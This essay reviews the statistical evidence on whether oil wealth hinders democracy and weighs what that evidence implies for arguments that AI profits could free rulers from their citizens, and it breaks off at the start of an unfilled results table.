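# What the disputed evidence on oil and democracy implies for the argument that AI profits would free rulers from their citizens

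## What does the AI-rent argument claim, and what does it take from oil states?

The AI-rent argument is that profits from artificial intelligence (AI) would free rulers from needing their citizens' labour and consent. Its proponents point out that governments that live off oil, above all in the Persian Gulf, tax their people lightly or not at all, and that voters in the Gulf monarchies cannot remove their rulers. They argue that if AI earned most of a country's income and the government could live off it, the government would have as little reason to heed its citizens as an oil monarchy has.

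Scholars of the Middle East developed the idea of the "rentier state" between 1970 and the late 1980s, long before the debate about AI. Ross (2001) began a second, statistical phase of research by testing the idea on 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* The hypothesis, which political scientists now call the political resource curse, is that resource wealth, above all oil, hinders democracy or prolongs autocracy. They still disagree about it. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that most published studies report a curse, but that substantial and credible ones report no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or occasionally a benefit to democracy.

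### Rent, and states that live on it

Resource rent is the income from a resource beyond the cost of producing it. The World Bank calculates it by subtracting a commodity's average production cost from its price and multiplying the difference by the quantity, according to Our World in Data. *Total natural resources rents (% of GDP)*, a data page from the French development-research foundation FERDI, includes a normal return on capital in those costs. A normal return is roughly what investors could have earned by investing elsewhere at similar risk.

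If a barrel of oil sells for $70, and wages, drilling, transport and a normal return to investors come to $25, the remaining $45 is rent. A country that pumps 100 million barrels a year earns $4.5 billion in rent, which is 30% of GDP if its GDP is $15 billion. If the price then falls to $50 and costs stay the same, the rent falls to $25, so a 29% drop in price cuts the rent by 44%. Adam Smith had this in mind when he wrote that wages and profits help to cause the price of a good, whereas rent is an effect of the price.

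AI rent is the same kind of surplus earned from AI systems, whether it goes to AI developers, chipmakers, other owners or the state. If a developer charges $100 for a month of automated bookkeeping that costs $40 to provide, including a normal return, the AI rent is $60. If rivals then offer the same service for $42, the rent falls to $2, but the human bookkeeper is still out of work. AI could therefore displace a lot of labour while yielding little rent. Earlier economists used the word "rent" only for income from gifts of nature, and AI isn't one. Its rents would depend on how few firms can supply it, whereas oil rents depend largely on geology.

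Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran's economy, defining it as a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Most of the essay concerned industrial development, but Smith and Waldner note that Mahdavy ended with a political point. He wrote that a government with such rents could grow without taxing anyone, which made it independent of its citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

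Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, turned the remark into a definition with four conditions: rents must predominate in the economy, since every economy has some; they must come from abroad; only a few people must work at producing them, while the majority distribute or spend them; and the government must be their main recipient. The Arab oil states of the time met all four. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenues and at least 95% of their exports, and it employed no more than 2 to 3% of their workers. For most purposes, a rentier state can be defined more loosely as one that funds itself mainly from rents, classically paid by foreigners, and not from taxes on its own people.

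The political scientist Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 volume *The Rentier State* with Beblawi, contrasted "allocation" states, which hand out money from abroad, with "production" states, which must draw their income from the domestic economy. Luciani wrote that an allocation state does not need an economic policy: "all it needs is an expenditure policy" (quoted in Gray, *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*).

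### Two ways in which oil money might protect a ruler

Mahdavy's remark contained two ideas, one about what citizens ask for and the other about what rulers can afford. Later writers have often treated them as one.

On the demand side, the argument is that citizens who pay no tax stop asking for a say in government. This reasoning draws on early modern England and France, where, on a common reading, subjects demanded representation because the crown wanted their money. Writers in the 1980s reversed the American revolutionaries' slogan to "no representation without taxation". Beblawi thought that Gulf citizens, with virtually no taxes to pay, were "far less demanding in terms of political participation". Ross calls this the taxation effect and cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. But he also quotes John Waterbury,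 who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how governments spent them. According to Waterbury, predatory taxation had led to revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy.

A slower route, which Ross calls the modernization effect, works on the demand side. Economic growth usually brings schooling and specialised jobs, which help people organise and give them skills to bargain with, but growth from oil may bring neither the schooling nor the jobs.

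On the supply side, the ruler can spend oil money on benefits for citizens and on armed force. Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait wanted the country's notable families to have a stake in the new state, so in the early 1950s he had the government buy land at prices that, by Beblawi's account, had hardly any relation to market prices. Other Gulf governments copied the scheme. Most citizens who wanted a government job got one. During the oil boom of the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. State spending can also keep independent groups from forming if businessmen and associations all come to depend on state favours.

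Ross points out that people in oil states may want democracy as much as people elsewhere but face a better-funded security service. The demand and supply sides can operate together, but they have different implications for AI. A government might collect large AI profits and still tax wages. If the demand side matters more, its taxpayers will keep asking for a say. But the wage tax will hardly matter if the supply side is more important, because the outcome will then depend on how much the ruler can spend without asking anyone.

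The early theorists overstated how much independence oil gives rulers. Gray argues that rentier governments can avoid democracy but never become truly autonomous from society. Since about 1990, the Gulf states have had to find well-paid work for fast-growing populations and answer Islamist critics, and some have created weak legislatures. On this revised view, a ruler still has to keep people tolerably satisfied. Anyone making the AI argument therefore needs a reason to think AI would free rulers more completely than oil has.

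### What citizens have to bargain with

That reason depends on leverage, meaning citizens' hold over their rulers. Citizens have fiscal leverage because they pay taxes, and labour leverage because they can withhold their work. They have coercive leverage because they supply the soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, and because they can threaten revolt.

Oil mainly weakens citizens' fiscal leverage. It also weakens their labour leverage, since a strike by everyone outside the oil industry would leave most of the government's income flowing, though the few workers who run the wells and terminals become more important. It weakens coercive leverage much less, because rulers who pay for soldiers with oil revenue still depend on people to serve. The Shah of Iran fell in 1979 after spending heavily on his armed forces. Writers on AI expect AI to weaken all three kinds of leverage.

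### *The Intelligence Curse*

Drago and Laine (2025) make the fullest use of the oil precedent in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published online in April 2025. The essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, following the AI company OpenAI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Drago and Laine expect AGI to replace office staff from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, because firms that keep human staff will lose to competitors that do not.

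The political part of the argument starts from the claim that powerful actors, including states and large companies, care about ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can affect their hold on power. A government that lives off its citizens' earnings gains when those citizens grow more productive, so it builds schools and roads and keeps the courts honest. AGI would remove this incentive. Drago and Laine write that it "looks a lot more like coal or oil than the plow". Like oil, it takes immense capital to develop. Control would probably rest with a few AI laboratories, the states that host them and the companies that supply chips, robots and electricity. Whoever lived off it would not need people for revenue. Drago and Laine do not think that a lasting preference for human workers would help much. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains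 nothing from educated citizens has no incentive to pay for the school.

They expect the effect to be stronger than oil's. Oil gives a government another source of income, but it still needs people to run the country, whereas AI and robots could take over work in the economy, the army and the bureaucracy. AI will also keep improving, and it does not run out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, and the people who would work in them, because its oil will not last forever. A state that lived off AGI would not. Revolt would also be less of a threat, because the state could identify its opponents early and might use autonomous drones against them.

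Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other governments' accounts come to resemble those of states that rely on oil or mining. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This warning sign is a crude gauge of accountability, because Norway, a secure democracy, gets about the same share of its revenue from oil as Congo gets from mining.

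In an online forum discussion of the series, one reader made a similar complaint. The reader did not believe the standard story of the resource curse, and argued that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to be useful examples and that nobody had come close to proving that good institutions alone spared Norway. Drago answered with passages from three scholars. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that the sources of a state's revenue shape its institutions, so countries living off the same export come to resemble one another unless they had already built a solid state. The historian Frederick Cooper described oil in Africa as a "spigot economy", which needs little labour, much of it foreign, and enriches whoever controls the tap. The sociologist Miguel Centeno showed how nineteenth-century Peru lived off guano, abolished a tax and never modernised its finances;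 in Chile, nitrate and iodine supplied half of government revenue by 1900.

These passages make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how these countries would have fared without the resource, which was the objection. They are also about building capable states, and none of them measures democracy. Karl is an awkward source to cite here, since by Smith and Waldner's account she held that Venezuela stayed a fairly stable democracy for decades because of its oil.

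### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in *Gradual Disempowerment*, from a broader starting point. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but AI could gradually remove it without any machine seizing power.

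The argument about states concerns taxes, the security forces and the legal system. If AI systems produce most of the output, they will also generate most of the tax revenue, and a government will have less reason to develop its citizens' skills. Police and soldiers now limit what a government can do, because they can refuse its orders and because it cannot badly mistreat the population they come from. Automated forces would remove both limits, and better surveillance could allow a government to stop a protest before it began. AI could also displace the discretion that judges and officials use when they apply the law.

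*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, uses oil states as an illustration. It says that the absence of taxation reduces citizens' engagement in politics and that a state with wealth to distribute can keep the loyalty of elites and the military, which covers both the demand side and the supply side. It cites the 1987 volume for this, but none of the later statistics. It relies more on the sociologist Charles Tilly's account of Europe, in which rulers became more responsive because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. If every finding about oil and democracy proved wrong, *Gradual Disempowerment* would lose an example, while *The Intelligence Curse* would lose its model.

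The two works also differ over the obvious remedy, which is to tax AI and share out the proceeds. Drago and Laine doubt that states would do it, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if states did, citizens living on government payments would no longer fund the government, and it would gain economic leverage over them.

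### The argument as five premises

Neither work sets the argument out in steps, but it needs at least these:

1. Rents weaken rulers' need for citizens.
2. The loss of that need makes rulers less accountable.
3. AI rents will be large relative to what people earn.
4. Rulers will be able to collect them.
5. Nothing else about AI will offset the effect.

Oil states can supply evidence on whether rents make rulers need their citizens less and whether accountability suffers as a result. To support worries about AI in the United States or Britain, that evidence must show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, not only that it helps existing dictatorships survive. Smith and Waldner complain that researchers long blurred these two findings.

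The size of AI rents depends on markets. In the bookkeeping example, competition might pass most of the gains to customers, or a few suppliers might keep them. A weaker argument, which would rely much less on oil, would survive without large rents. Automation could by itself take away people's labour and coercive leverage, as the AI researcher Ben Garfinkel had argued earlier.

AI departs furthest from Beblawi's definition on whether rulers could collect the rents. Gulf governments received oil money directly, whereas AI profits go first to companies, so a state has to tax those companies, take shares in them or seize them. This poses some difficulty for Drago and Laine, who expect states to live off taxes on AI companies but also expect competition between states to discourage one of the main uses of such a tax. If competition keeps the tax low in general, the companies become the rentiers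 and the government may end up depending on them.

The condition that rents come from abroad fits AI no better. Beblawi required it because rent that residents of one country pay each other depends on a strong productive sector at home, and therefore on a productive class that the ruler has to deal with. In a country with its own AI industry, much of the AI rent would come from domestic customers, which should preserve some of the people's leverage while they still do most of the producing. Full automation would remove the productive class without removing the productive sector, a possibility Beblawi had no reason to consider.

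Drago and Laine present the curse as the default outcome, and they hope to create offsetting effects. They want AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, with control of it spread widely, and institutions that answer more closely to citizens.

### Losing a say and losing a living

The argument as described so far is about accountability, but its proponents sometimes mean that citizens would lose their say in government and sometimes that governments would stop providing for them. Ross made much the same complaint about the oil literature in 2001, saying that writers often conflated the claim that oil makes states less democratic with the claim that it makes governments worse at promoting development.

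Beblawi described rentier states that kept their citizens quiet by giving them jobs, free or very cheap schooling and health care, and sometimes extravagant prices for their land. In *The Intelligence Curse*, by contrast, Drago and Laine write that rentier states have no incentive to pay ordinary people or invest in them, and they expect states that live off AI to slash public spending. They acknowledge that some rentier states are generous and others are not, and they cite Oman and Equatorial Guinea as opposite cases with similar resource income per head. But they borrow a mechanism, in which untaxed citizens go quiet, that was meant to explain the generous kind.

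*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes the outcomes more clearly. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but still unable to influence how their country is run. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Statistics on oil and democracy are relevant to the first outcome but provide almost no evidence about whether a ruler who no longer needs his people will feed them. Answering that question requires evidence on how much oil-funded governments spend, on whom, and what they fear.

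## Does oil wealth make countries less democratic than they would have been?

Researchers cannot observe Saudi Arabia without its oil, so they have to estimate oil's effect on its politics by comparison. Much of the dispute since 2001 has been about which comparison to use. Some studies compare oil states with other countries, some compare them with their own past, and some compare how quickly oil states and other countries became more democratic. Their findings range from oil clearly harming democracy to oil slightly helping it.

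### Comparing oil states with other countries

In 2001 Ross compared countries with one another, measuring oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP and democracy by the Polity score, a yearly index of how democratic a country's institutions are. He put the score on a scale from 0 to 10, while the main later studies used 0 to 100. Between 1966 and 1997, among countries with similar incomes, earlier scores and proportions of Muslims, those that exported more fuel relative to GDP had lower scores five years later.

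Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark shows the weakness of this approach. Saudi Arabia has a great deal of oil and an absolute monarchy, while Denmark has a little oil and is a democracy. But Denmark was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and the two countries also differ in religion, neighbours, the age of their institutions and much else. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that somebody has measured, such as income. If something unmeasured goes with both oil and monarchy, oil will seem to cause monarchy even if it doesn't.

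Ross added indicators for region in order to compare mainly neighbouring countries. When the political scientist Ranjit Lall re-ran the analysis in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, adding indicators for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reduced the estimated effect of oil by almost half. With an indicator for the Arabian Peninsula instead of the Middle East, the reduction was nearly two-thirds. Much of the original correlation was therefore a difference between regions.

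The measure of oil was also flawed. Fuel exports as a share of GDP measure resource dependence, which can rise even when resource abundance, meaning resource income per head, does not. Suppose a country earns $5 billion from oil and $15 billion from everything else, so oil makes up 25% of its GDP. If a civil war halves the rest of the economy, oil's share rises to 40%, even though oil income hasn't changed. The economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue that conflict and poor institutions do cause dependence in this way, according to *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute. But they find that abundance goes with better institutions and faster growth. Later studies of democracy mostly use oil income per head.

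Social scientists call this kind of problem endogeneity, meaning that the outcome may shape the supposed cause, or something else may drive both. Oil income per head also has this problem. Where oil lies depends on geology, but governments decide how hard to look for it and how fast to pump it. A ruler whose officials cannot collect an income tax may raise money by licensing drilling early and selling as much oil as possible. Weak states would then have more oil income and less democracy even if oil did no political harm.

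The evidence for that last argument is thin. A conference paper by the political scientist Stephen Meserve found no predictable link between exploratory drilling and a rough measure of how centralised a regime was. The bias could also run the other way. Andersen and Ross (2014) point out in *The Big Oil Change* that rich democracies invest much more in extraction than other countries do. If democracy raises oil production, simple comparisons will make oil look less harmful to democracy than it is.

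One way around endogeneity is to use an instrument, something that affects a country's politics only by changing its oil income. Kristopher Ramsay (2011) used natural disasters in other regions, because a distant hurricane can raise the oil price without otherwise affecting, say, Nigeria. Across 48 oil producers between 1968 and 2002, he found that higher oil income lowered Polity scores. Haber and Menaldo, whose own study pointed the other way, objected that big exporters usually respond to such shocks by pumping more, so the instrument may partly reflect which countries are big exporters. The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Even the smallest of Lall's re-estimates implies that doubling a country's oil income per head lowers its score by about 17 points out of 100, far more than studies using other methods have found.

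### Comparing each country with itself

Researchers can instead look at whether a given country's score falls as its oil income rises. They do this with country fixed effects, a device that removes lasting differences between countries. In its simplest form the model is

score(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × oil(i, t) + error

where i is the country and t is the year. The term a(i) is a separate constant for each country. It absorbs whatever about Denmark or Saudi Arabia stays the same throughout, such as its location or its colonial past. The term b(t) absorbs whatever moved the whole world in a given year, such as the collapse of communism. The coefficient β then gives the change in the score that goes with a change in oil income, beyond the country's own average and the world trend. Denmark's high average no longer counts as evidence about oil, and neither does Saudi Arabia's low one. Differences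 that change over time can still mislead.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied a model of this kind to 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence that oil makes countries less democratic. Each extra $1,000 of oil income per head was associated with a rise of 0.055 points in the following year's Polity score, on the scale from 0 to 100. In the model, a country's score also moves back towards its usual level, closing 8.7% of any gap each year. A permanent rise of $1,000 would therefore eventually add 0.055 / 0.087, or about 0.6 points. This estimated gain is statistically significant but tiny.

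Haber and Menaldo also plotted resource income against Polity score for each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight of them, democracy tended to fall as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 they saw no clear pattern. For 18 countries they had figures on the share of government revenue that came from resources, and their tests found no stable long-run relationship between that share and the Polity score.

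Andersen and Ross replied that the country-by-country tests had no control group. Suppose an oil state's democracy score climbs from 20 to 30 while the average for countries without oil climbs from 40 to 65. If the oil state is compared only with its own past, it has gained 10 points and oil seems to have done no harm or even helped, but the state has fallen 15 points further behind the others. Similarly, the 34 oil states on Haber and Menaldo's list became more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world democratized further and faster.

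That objection invalidates the graphs and the single-country tests, which take up about half of the 2011 article. It is weaker against the model with 163 countries, because the year terms already compare each country with the rest of the world. Haber and Menaldo also ran tests on the gap between each oil state and its neighbours without oil. Andersen and Ross needed a second argument, about dates, to explain those results away.

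### A break around 1980

No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860, and none produced as much as $100 worth per head (in 2007 dollars) until Mexico did in 1918. Only four countries had passed that mark by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Most of the two centuries in the dataset therefore contain almost no information about oil's effect on democracy. Andersen and Ross also argue that oil became politically harmful only after governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. If so, an average over the whole period would hide a recent effect.

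They first counted how often countries became democratic. The table gives the yearly chance of this happening, in per cent, using two thresholds of oil income per head.

| Period | Below $100 | Above $100 | Below $500 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

The differences are negligible before 1981 but large afterwards. A dictatorship with a 3.7% chance of becoming democratic each year has about a 56% chance of doing so within 22 years. At 1.56% a year the chance is about 29%, and at 0.74% it is about 15%.

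These are raw counts, so they have the same weakness as the comparison between Saudi Arabia and Denmark. Andersen and Ross therefore went back to Haber and Menaldo's model, with its fixed effects and controls, and let the coefficient on oil differ before and after 1980. The coefficient fell significantly, but a fall from slightly positive to zero could also be significant, so the later value itself has to be below zero. With a break in 1980, it is negative but not statistically significant. It becomes significant with a break in 1982, peaks with a break in 1984 and stays significant for every break they tried up to 1990.

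Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, notes that Haber and Menaldo considered whether the curse began after 1973, and that their conclusion did not change when they ran a test without the earlier years. Andersen and Ross are therefore not quite fair when they write that Haber and Menaldo assumed an unchanging relationship between oil and democracy. The two sides' results also conflict less than they seem to, since Andersen and Ross's own estimates show no harm to democracy when they place the break in 1976. The two sides are close to agreeing about the 1970s, but they disagree about how to interpret an effect that appears only if the later period starts a few years into the 1980s.

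A delay is plausible because political institutions change slowly and many oil states keep savings funds that protect their budgets from a bad year. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil five years to act instead of one, the estimated harm to democracy grew almost fivefold. But they tried several delays, and quoting the one with the largest effect can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The dates also fit a different explanation, which is that oil may have protected rulers just as well in 1960 without the effect showing up in the statistics. Few countries of any kind were becoming democratic before the 1980s, as the table shows, so there was little for oil to prevent. Then, in the 1980s and 1990s, dictatorships fell across Latin America, eastern Europe and much of Africa and Asia. Andersen and Ross combine the two explanations. They think that oil governments gained the money to resist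 in the 1970s and could then hold out when other dictatorships fell. They concede that they cannot prove this without better data on when each country took over its oil industry.

On either account, oil states did not as a rule become less democratic than they had been. They failed to keep up.

### How large is the effect?

Andersen and Ross prefer a simpler model than Haber and Menaldo's. In their model, a country's Polity score depends directly on its score and its oil income five years earlier. They report the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in oil income, a conventional yardstick for a large but not extreme difference, which here is $2,618 per head. Such a rise lowers the score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 with the break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with the break in 1984.

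The smaller estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of about 0.4, while the interval for the larger estimate runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a fall of 7.2. Polity scores originally ran from −10 to 10 in whole steps, so one step equals 5 points on the scale from 0 to 100, and the larger estimate is about one step. A fall of that size would not turn a democracy into a dictatorship, but it would be worth knowing about if it occurred in many countries.

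Andersen and Ross give long-run effects of 0.6 and 2.9 points, which are smaller than the short-run effects of 1 and 4.7 points. This looks like a mistake. In their model, about 60% of a country's score carries over from one five-year period to the next. If oil income rises and stays high, each period adds a new effect to what remains of the earlier ones, so the total should grow. Dividing the short-run effects by 1 − 0.6 gives long-run effects of about 2.5 and 12 points.

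The model also assumes that each extra dollar of oil income has the same effect. With the 1984 break, it implies that oil income of $500 per head lowers a country's democracy score by less than 1 point over five years, while $20,000 per head lowers it by about 36. Only a few small, rich producers have oil incomes close to $20,000 per head, so an average estimated this way can depend heavily on them.

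Another way to judge the size of oil's effect is by how much more of the variation in countries' democracy scores the model explains when it includes oil. Without oil, it explains 46% of the variation within countries since 1945. Adding oil, and allowing its effect to change in 1984, raises this to 46.34%. But oil can affect scores only in countries that have it and, on this account, only after 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that about 12% of the observations meet both conditions, which means oil explains about 3% of the variation within that group. If oil affects only autocracies, which make up about two-thirds of the group, the figure is about 4.5%.

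That last figure is a rough scaling-up, not a separate estimate. It rests on the assumptions that all of oil's explanatory power comes from the affected autocracies and that their scores vary as much as other countries' do. Even if it is correct, other causes account for more than 95% of what happened in those countries. Andersen and Ross consider these effects large and say the models probably understate them by mixing autocracies with democracies, where other studies find no average effect. "Large" seems generous for the 1980 break but is easier to defend for the 1984 one.

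### The missing dictatorships

Lall noticed that all these studies have a problem with missing data. Dictatorships publish less data than democracies, and most researchers drop any observation that is missing one of their variables, so they drop dictatorships more often. In the datasets on oil and democracy that Lall examined, an average of 23% of the entries were blank, compared with 14% in 114 other recent datasets on comparative politics.

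Missing data distorted the two most prominent studies in opposite directions. Ross's 2001 dataset listed 157 countries, but about a quarter dropped out of the analysis because of missing values. These were disproportionately dictatorships with little or no oil, which are evidence against a resource curse. Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 67% of the observations it could have used. The omitted observations had lower democracy scores and higher resource income than those it kept, and they included data on 33 oil-producing autocracies, among them every major producer that has never become democratic.

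Lall's remedy, multiple imputation, is standard in medicine and much of social science. A computer creates several complete datasets by filling each blank with plausible values based on patterns in the rest of the data. The researcher analyzes each dataset, averages the results and widens the margin of error according to how much they differ. This keeps Libya in the comparison, although its actual figures remain unknown.

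Once Lall had done this, the effect of oil that Ross originally found shrank to about a quarter of its former size, and with regional indicators it was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo's slight positive effect became a slight negative one that was not statistically significant. The change after 1980, however, became stronger. Adding up Lall's coefficients gives a loss of about 0.23 points a year for each $1,000 of oil income per head, compared with 0.10 in Andersen and Ross's version with the same break.

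Lall also re-examined studies that followed only autocracies. In a 2012 book, Ross had found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely between 1980 and 2006 but had no clear effect between 1960 and 1979. Lall found the same pattern with imputed data. For the later period, the coefficients imply that a dictatorship with ten times as much oil income as another has about 26% lower odds of democratising in any year, or 37% lower after imputation. Joseph Wright, Erika Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) separated differences between countries from changes within them. They found that countries with more oil democratised less often, but not that a country became less likely to democratise as its own oil income rose. Within countries, more oil mainly protected a dictatorship from being overthrown by another. Lall reports that their results fit the common pattern fully after imputation, so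 in this case the evidence for a curse depends on the imputed values.

Imputation is reliable only if the recorded data can predict the missing values. If a government hides figures because they are unusually bad, the imputed values will be too ordinary. Lall accepts this but expects little bias, since a country's Polity score predicts quite well whether its data will be missing. Discarding two-thirds of the observations is surely worse. Lall obtains agreement across studies with different methods, which is the best evidence that something changed around 1980, though several of those studies use the same countries in the same years.

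### States that owe their existence to oil

Imputation cannot fill another gap in the data, because it concerns countries that do not exist. Smith and Waldner argue that the evidence from the small monarchies on the eastern shore of the Arabian Peninsula suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be counted.

Suppose a colonial power protects ten small sheikhdoms, all ruled by hereditary families, and four of them have oil. The oil gives that power a reason to defend the four and gives their rulers the means to refuse a merger, so all four become independent states. Larger neighbours absorb the other six. A political scientist who later lists the world's countries will find four oil-rich monarchies and no similar monarchies without oil. Oil will appear to have caused monarchy, although it only affected which of the monarchies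 became independent.

Real cases resemble this sketch. The sultans and sheikhs of the Aden hinterland, who had no oil income, lost their territories to the new republic of South Yemen in 1967, while Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain became states. Outside the Gulf, *Colonial origins of the resource curse* makes a related argument about Brunei and traces the link between oil and sovereignty to the first exploration under British rule. Brunei stayed out of Malaysia in 1963 and has been an independent sultanate since 1984.

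When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find a political resource curse. They conclude that any curse occurs overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. These countries had other features that might have kept them autocratic: societies organised by tribe, no peasantry or class of large landlords, and hardly any state institutions before the mid-twentieth century.

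Fixed effects do not solve the problem because they remove only the Gulf monarchies' low average scores. If those scores stay low while the rest of the world democratises, the widening gap still affects the estimated effect of oil. These monarchies also have the highest oil incomes per head. Andersen and Ross list 11 countries that already earned more than $500 per head from oil in 1970, and six of them are monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula.

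Lall thinks earlier work went wrong by leaving out long-lasting oil autocracies, and adds them back to the data. Smith and Waldner think the most prominent of those autocracies are poor evidence, because without oil they might have been provinces of a larger state. Both criticisms can be right, but it is harder to say how much of the post-1980 effect depends on the Gulf. If missing data had already removed many Gulf observations from Andersen and Ross's regressions, as Lall's description suggests, part of their effect came from elsewhere. A test that used imputed data but left out the small Gulf monarchies would help settle this.

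The United States and China do not owe their existence as states to AI, and no plausible future government will. So if oil is associated with autocracy mainly because it helped a few hereditary rulers obtain states of their own, AI profits cannot have a comparable effect. Any precedent for AI would then have to come from oil producers whose existence as states did not depend on oil.

### Latin America is not the Gulf

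Those other producers have gone in different directions since the early 1980s. Smith and Waldner find that the oil states of Latin America became democratic while those of the Middle East stayed firmly autocratic. In Africa, most made some progress towards democracy and then stalled, and a few slid back. In South-east Asia, some democratised and the rest remained dictatorships. Mexico and Indonesia, two big producers with long-standing authoritarian governments, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

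Ross's 2012 figures, as Lall reproduces them, show the same contrast. In most of the world, more oil income made a dictatorship less likely to become democratic. In Latin America it made democratisation more likely, with or without imputed values, so a single worldwide average is inaccurate both for Latin America and for most other countries.

It is less certain why the regions differ. Smith and Waldner point to the institutions through which autocrats ruled and the social groups that supported them, neither of which oil wholly determined. On this view, the size or even the direction of oil's effect depends on other conditions. Almost everyone now accepts some version of this. Herb could find few scholars, perhaps none, who still defend an oil curse that works the same way everywhere, and he notes that Andersen and Ross's own argument is conditional, since it applies only after the 1970s.

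Herb goes further and doubts that the average effect is worth estimating. If oil acts through many channels, and each depends on several local circumstances, a statistical model needs a separate term for each combination. There are fewer than 200 countries, and not many of them have much oil, so there are too few cases to estimate all those terms. He recommends careful case studies instead. That seems right for explaining why Mexico and Saudi Arabia turned out so differently. But case studies have difficulty showing what would have happened without the oil, and they don't give forecasters a starting estimate for the effect of a new kind of rent. Even a weak average is of some use for that, as long as forecasters don't treat it as a law.

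### What survives

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) said there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This claim is narrower than the question he asked in 2001, whether oil hinders democracy. He wrote the review before Lall's reanalysis and the work on survivorship. Smith and Waldner, writing later, judge that very few studies credibly address endogeneity. The findings now stand roughly as follows, from the best supported claim to the worst.

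1. Since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have become democratic less often than other dictatorships. The evidence for this as a description is strong. It appears in simple counts as well as in regressions, and filling in the missing data does not remove it.

2. Oil itself caused part of that difference. The evidence is moderate. The result survives country fixed effects, but its size depends on the break year, and the estimate for 1980 is too imprecise to exclude zero.

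3. Oil has this effect in countries outside the Arabian Peninsula. The evidence is weak and mixed. Smith and Waldner find no general curse after their correction, and in Latin America the relationship runs the other way.

4. Oil makes countries less democratic whatever the period and place. The evidence is against this. There is no sign of it before the late 1970s, when admittedly few countries had much oil, and the regional differences since then are too large for a uniform effect.

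The AI-rent argument needs at least the second claim, and for most countries it needs the third as well.

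## Do resource revenues bring down democracies that already exist?

The best-supported finding about oil concerns dictatorships that failed to become democratic. The United States and Britain are already democracies, so for countries like them the question is whether rents can also weaken or destroy a democracy.

Oil could keep dictatorships from becoming democratic, or it could bring down existing democracies. These effects are easy to confuse, since either would leave oil states less democratic than other countries. Suppose that 50 dictatorships each have a 4% chance of becoming democratic in any year. After 20 years, about 22 of them will still be dictatorships. If oil halves the yearly chance, about 33 will still be dictatorships. A comparison of countries would then show more dictatorship among those with oil, even though oil had not brought down any democracies.

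### One model for dictatorships and democracies

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested whether resource revenues keep dictatorships in place and whether they bring down democracies. In the theory they start from, oil money protects a ruler by heading off pressure for democracy, whether it quietens taxpayers or pays for police. It can't do that if citizens can already vote a government out and parliament already controls the budget. Wiens and colleagues therefore expected resources to help dictatorships survive but to have no effect on whether democracies do.

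They classify each country as a democracy or an autocracy in each year instead of giving it a score. Their data cover 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, with 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. This method misses a gradual loss of press freedom or fair courts unless the country stops counting as a democracy.

They prefer to measure resource dependence rather than abundance because they think rulers bargain with people who can withhold revenue, for instance by moving a business abroad. The best measure would be the share of government revenue that comes from resources, but they had that data for fewer than 20 countries. Instead, they use oil income as a share of GDP, and in another version the combined income from oil, gas, coal and metals.

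Leaving out the control variables, the model is

chance of democracy this year = Λ(a + b × R + c × R × D + d × D)

where R is last year's resource share and D is 1 if the country was a democracy last year and 0 if it was not. The function Λ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For an autocracy D is 0, so the effect of resources is b. For a democracy it is b + c. The model also takes account of income, growth and civil war. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

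| Resource measure | Effect in autocracies (b) | Difference in democracies (c) | Effect in democracies (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
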